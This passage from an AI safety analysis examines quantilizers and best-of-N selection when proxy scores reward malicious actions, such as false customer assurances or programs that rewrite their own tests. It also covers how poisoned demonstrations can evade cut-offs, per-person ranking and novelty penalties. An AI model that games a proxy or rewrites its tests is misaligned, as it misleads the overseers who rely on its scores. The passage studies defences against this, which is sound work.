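Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, argues against choosing q based on a limit on hidden cost, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Gillen would instead measure how accurate the proxy is on ordinary actions, for example by using data held back from training. The earlier guarantee, average score minus k/q, then applies with k as the average gap between the proxy and the true value.

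This works well in the earlier example with 2,000 excellent replies and 200 false assurances among 100,000. The false assurances score 100 but are worth −100, and all other scores are accurate, so k is 0.4, and the guarantee is highest at q = 2.2%, which is the best setting. But a held-back sample of 300 replies has a 55% chance of containing no false assurances, in which case the proxy would look perfect and the smallest possible q would look best.

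Designers can learn more by checking how accurate the proxy is where its scores are highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) develops a diagnostic for this in best-of-N sampling and presents it as an audit before deployment. The audit needs an independent source of correct answers. Even designers with a good estimate may allow more optimization than it supports. A commenter on Gillen's post wrote that it will always be tempting to let an agent optimize a little more, because each small step does little damage until one crosses a threshold.

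A similar remedy for best-of-N is to choose randomly among the candidates while favouring high scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* tested this with 75 candidate robot movements per decision. No single degree of randomness was best on both measures for every kind of simulator error, so the researchers call the remedy a modest mitigation.

### Dropping the highest scores

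If the malicious actions have the highest scores, the agent can skip them and pick from the next ones down. In the example above, skipping the top 0.2% and taking the next 1% leaves only excellent honest replies, worth 90 on average, compared with 72.7 for the best choice of q alone. But the designers have to know how far down the ranking the false assurances go. If they skip only the top 0.1%, 100 false assurances remain among the 1,000 selected replies, and the average worth is 71.

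Skipping the highest-scoring replies can also raise the cap. Suppose the company starts with the top 1% of its 100,000 replies and drops the higher-scoring half. The agent now picks from 500 replies instead of 1,000, so the cap rises from 100 to 200. If 100 false assurances rank between 501st and 1,000th, their share of picks doubles from 10% to 20%. The company can restore the cap to 100 by adding the next 500 replies, but this lowers the average score.

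The table compares these options when scores follow a bell curve and malicious actions are rare. The last three columns give the amplification factor when malicious actions score one, two or three standard deviations (SD) higher on average than honest ones.

| Part of the ranking selected | Cap | Average score, in SD | Factor at 1 SD | Factor at 2 SD | Factor at 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 2.67 | 9 | 37 | 75 |
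| Top 2.5% | 40 | 2.34 | 7 | 21 | 34 |
| From 0.5% to 1% | 200 | 2.44 | 7 | 18 | 17 |
| From 0.5% to 1.5% | 100 | 2.34 | 6 | 15 | 13 |

The second and fourth rows have the same average score. Skipping the top multiplies malicious actions less in all three columns, but its worst case is two and a half times as bad. The worst case matters if someone plants the malicious actions, because they can choose actions that fall just below the cut-off if they know about it.

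#### Can skipping the top ever be optimal?

In the LessWrong forum post *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Alex_Altair (2023) asked why a quantilizer shouldn't pick between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles. One person replied that this can be optimal under a different assumption about where the proxy fails, and pointed to Gillen's derivation.

In that derivation, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible true values of each plan. The designers know only that these probabilities are accurate on average for ordinary plans. Gillen finds the selection rule with the best worst-case result consistent with that knowledge. This rule sometimes excludes the top-scoring plans because the estimates for them are too noisy. If the designers instead know the average gap between the proxy and the true value, the best rule is always a quantilizer.

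So the agent needs some sign that its top scores are unreliable. At the support desk, a model that predicts a reply's worth from the customer's rating might assign as much certainty to false assurances as to honest replies. The agent would then have no reason to skip the false assurances.

Another respondent accepted skipping the highest-ranked actions for simple jobs such as stacking blocks, where a 99th-percentile action is good enough and most of the danger lies around the 99.99th percentile. For harder goals, the respondent warned that a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is not a 99th-percentile plan, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. Ordinary quantilizers have the same problem when they select each step separately. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* concludes that the cutoff would probably help, but that this is hard to prove without many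 extra assumptions.

For a single decision, an agent that skips the top and picks from a band holding a share w of the base distribution has an expected cost of at most 1/w times the base cost. But a quantilizer with q = w has the same bound and a higher average score, so it has the better guarantee by the optimality result that Carey restates. Skipping the top makes sense only if designers have evidence that the errors are there.

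Toy models show that a proxy's errors aren't always confined to the highest scores. *AISC team report* (Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues, 2023) simulated proxies that equal the true value plus a random error. When some actions had much noisier scores than others, the highest-scoring actions were not the best choice, which supports skipping them. In another model, the errors clustered around −1, 0 and 1, and the proxy was misleading at intermediate scores too. Suppose true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and errors are exactly −1, 0 or 1. An action that scores 0.6 must then be worth −0.4, while one that scores 1.4 is worth 0.4. Skipping the top scores would remove some of the best actions and keep the worst.

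### Ranking each person's actions separately

A few people who exploit the score can fill the top of a shared ranking. The company can prevent this by taking the top 1% of each clerk's replies, then picking a clerk at random and one of that clerk's selected replies. If a share α of the clerks is malicious, they supply a share α of the picks at any q.

Suppose 100 clerks have each sent 1,000 replies. One clerk gave 100 false assurances, all with top ratings, and the others gave none. If the agent samples from the top 1% of all replies ranked together, it gives a false assurance 10% of the time. If it samples from the top 1% of each clerk's replies instead, that clerk's ten selected replies are all false, but they are only ten of the 1,000 selected, so the rate is 1%. This is still ten times the original rate of 0.1%, because selection discards that clerk's honest replies.

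Separate ranking doesn't help when misconduct is widespread but occasional. If every clerk gave one false assurance, each clerk's top ten would include it, and the agent would give a false assurance 10% of the time, as it would with a shared ranking.

With separate ranking, the agent no longer favours better clerks, so the worst clerk supplies as many picks as the best. If half the variance in ratings comes from differences between clerks, separate ranking at q = 1% raises the average rating by 1.9 standard deviations instead of 2.7. If those differences account for 90% of the variance, the gain is only 0.8. The method also needs many recordings per person, since a clerk's 50 replies can't be narrowed further than the top 2%.

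A malicious clerk can get around the equal weighting by using false identities, which computer security researchers call a Sybil attack. If the one malicious clerk opens 99 more accounts, 100 of the 199 accounts are malicious and supply about half the picks. The company could weight each account by its number of replies, so that spreading the same replies over more accounts wouldn't help, but a saboteur could then submit more replies. An employer can check who its clerks are, which is much harder for someone who collects anonymous demonstrations online. If a single model produced all the demonstrations, there is only one demonstrator, so separate ranking is the same as ordinary quantilization.

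### Penalizing unusual actions

Yu and colleagues, who measured how accuracy falls as best-of-N becomes more selective, also tested a method called caution to prevent the fall. It lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the model's usual ones, on the theory that the proxy is least reliable on such answers.

To measure how unusual an answer is, they trained a small network, the predictor, on typical answers from the language model. The predictor learned to reproduce part of the scoring model's internal activity for each answer. It does this well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unfamiliar ones. The agent then picks the answer with the highest value of

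score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, the largest setting tested.

| Test | Score only | Score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to grade-school problems, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions. But on the two harder tests, the agent did best when it ignored the score and chose the most typical answer. The score was misleading on those tests, and the penalty helped partly by reducing the score's influence.

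For one question, a long wrong answer without the required format scored highest of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, a short correct answer rose from 976th to first. Nobody had planted the wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well caution works against malicious demonstrations.

Caution can't catch a malicious action that looks ordinary. "Your connection is working again" reads the same whether or not it is true, and the predictor will have learned from many similar replies. The analysis by Yu and colleagues assumes that the proxy is wrong only in unfamiliar respects, but a proxy that rewards a false assurance is wrong about a familiar kind of reply. A program that rewrites its own test is easier to catch if such programs are rare in the predictor's training data. But if the language model has learned the trick from contaminated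 demonstrations, its typical answers may include it.

The penalty can even increase the malicious share. Suppose 100 false assurances are in the company's top 1,000 replies and another 100 are just below. If the penalty pushes 100 unusual but honest replies out of the top 1,000, the second 100 false assurances can take their places, raising the malicious share from 10% to 20%. The cap doesn't change, because the penalized score is another proxy.

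Caution also discards some of the inventive solutions that make selection worthwhile. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize the rival method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which keeps the overall distribution of selected answers close to the original. They consider it too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including those the proxy scores correctly.

### Imitation methods built for corrupted demonstrations

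Some imitation methods aim to learn good behaviour even when part of the data is bad. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) allows an adversary to replace a share ε of the examples with anything, but assumes the rest come from an expert who acts nearly optimally.

Ordinary imitation minimizes the average error over all examples, so a few extreme ones can distort the result. Liu and colleagues instead divide the examples at random into small batches, compute the average error in each and train on the batch with the median error. If a fraction ε of the examples is corrupted, each batch holds at most 1/(3ε) examples, or 33 if ε is 1%. With N examples, there are at least 3εN batches, and the εN corrupted examples can affect at most a third of them, so most batches are clean. Liu and colleagues state their result for any ε below 50%, but a batch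 must hold at least one example, which limits ε to about 33%.

In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, with 60,000 examples and contamination of up to 20%, ordinary imitation failed badly, while the robust method performed almost as well as ordinary imitation does on clean data. The corrupted actions were either random or at the limits of what the robot could do. A quantilizer would probably discard most such actions anyway because they score badly.

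#### Does the guarantee survive selection?

Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy stays close to the expert's. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. Their upper bound on the average squared distance has two main terms. One shrinks as the dataset grows, and the other is proportional to ε and doesn't shrink.

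That guarantee is too weak to protect a quantilizer. Suppose the first part is negligible and the second equals ε. With ε = 0.1%, the distance can be √0.001, or 3.2%. Even if the expert never acts maliciously, the learned policy could do so 3.2% of the time, and a 1% quantilizer could then pick a malicious action every time. The bound for an exact copy of the contaminated data was 10%. Under these assumptions, the guarantee rules out a quantilizer that always acts maliciously only if ε is below q², which is 1 in 10,000 at q = 1%.

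The learned policy may be much better than its guarantee. But the experiments measured average reward over 20 trials, and that average would hardly change if the policy acted maliciously once in 1,000 decisions.

#### What other methods assume

Liu and colleagues compared their method with one that repeatedly retrains a policy, giving more weight to examples that were likely under the previous version. They warn that this can backfire when bad examples start with a large weight. Other methods they discuss need either more practice in the environment or human annotations for each demonstration, and annotators could miss a convincing false assurance.

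Reweighting also changes the mix of actions the agent selects from. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions, with a 2% chance of an excellent one, a 0.1% chance of a malicious one, and an ordinary one the rest of the time. If the policy can copy any distribution exactly, one round of reweighting roughly squares the two small probabilities, to 0.04% and 0.0001%. The excellent action is now 400 times as likely as the malicious one, up from 20 times, but the agent needs about 2,400 samples on average to find it. On a hard task where exploits outnumber honest successes, the same step increases the ratio of exploits to honest successes.

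Many robustness tests use random noise. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) replaced between 1% and 50% of actions in an Atari game with random ones. Its method scored between about 8,900 and 12,400, compared with about 11,500 without noise. This shows that the method can tolerate random errors, but not whether it can tolerate competent misconduct.

Demonstrations that consistently teach the wrong behaviour are closer to malicious ones. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026), 30 of 130 demonstrations taught a robot to carry an object towards the wrong release point. On the real robot, this knocked over the target object. The study excludes random noise because ordinary fine-tuning already works better there. But it tests how to remove the influence of demonstrations that somebody has already identified, so designers would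 still need a way to find the malicious ones.
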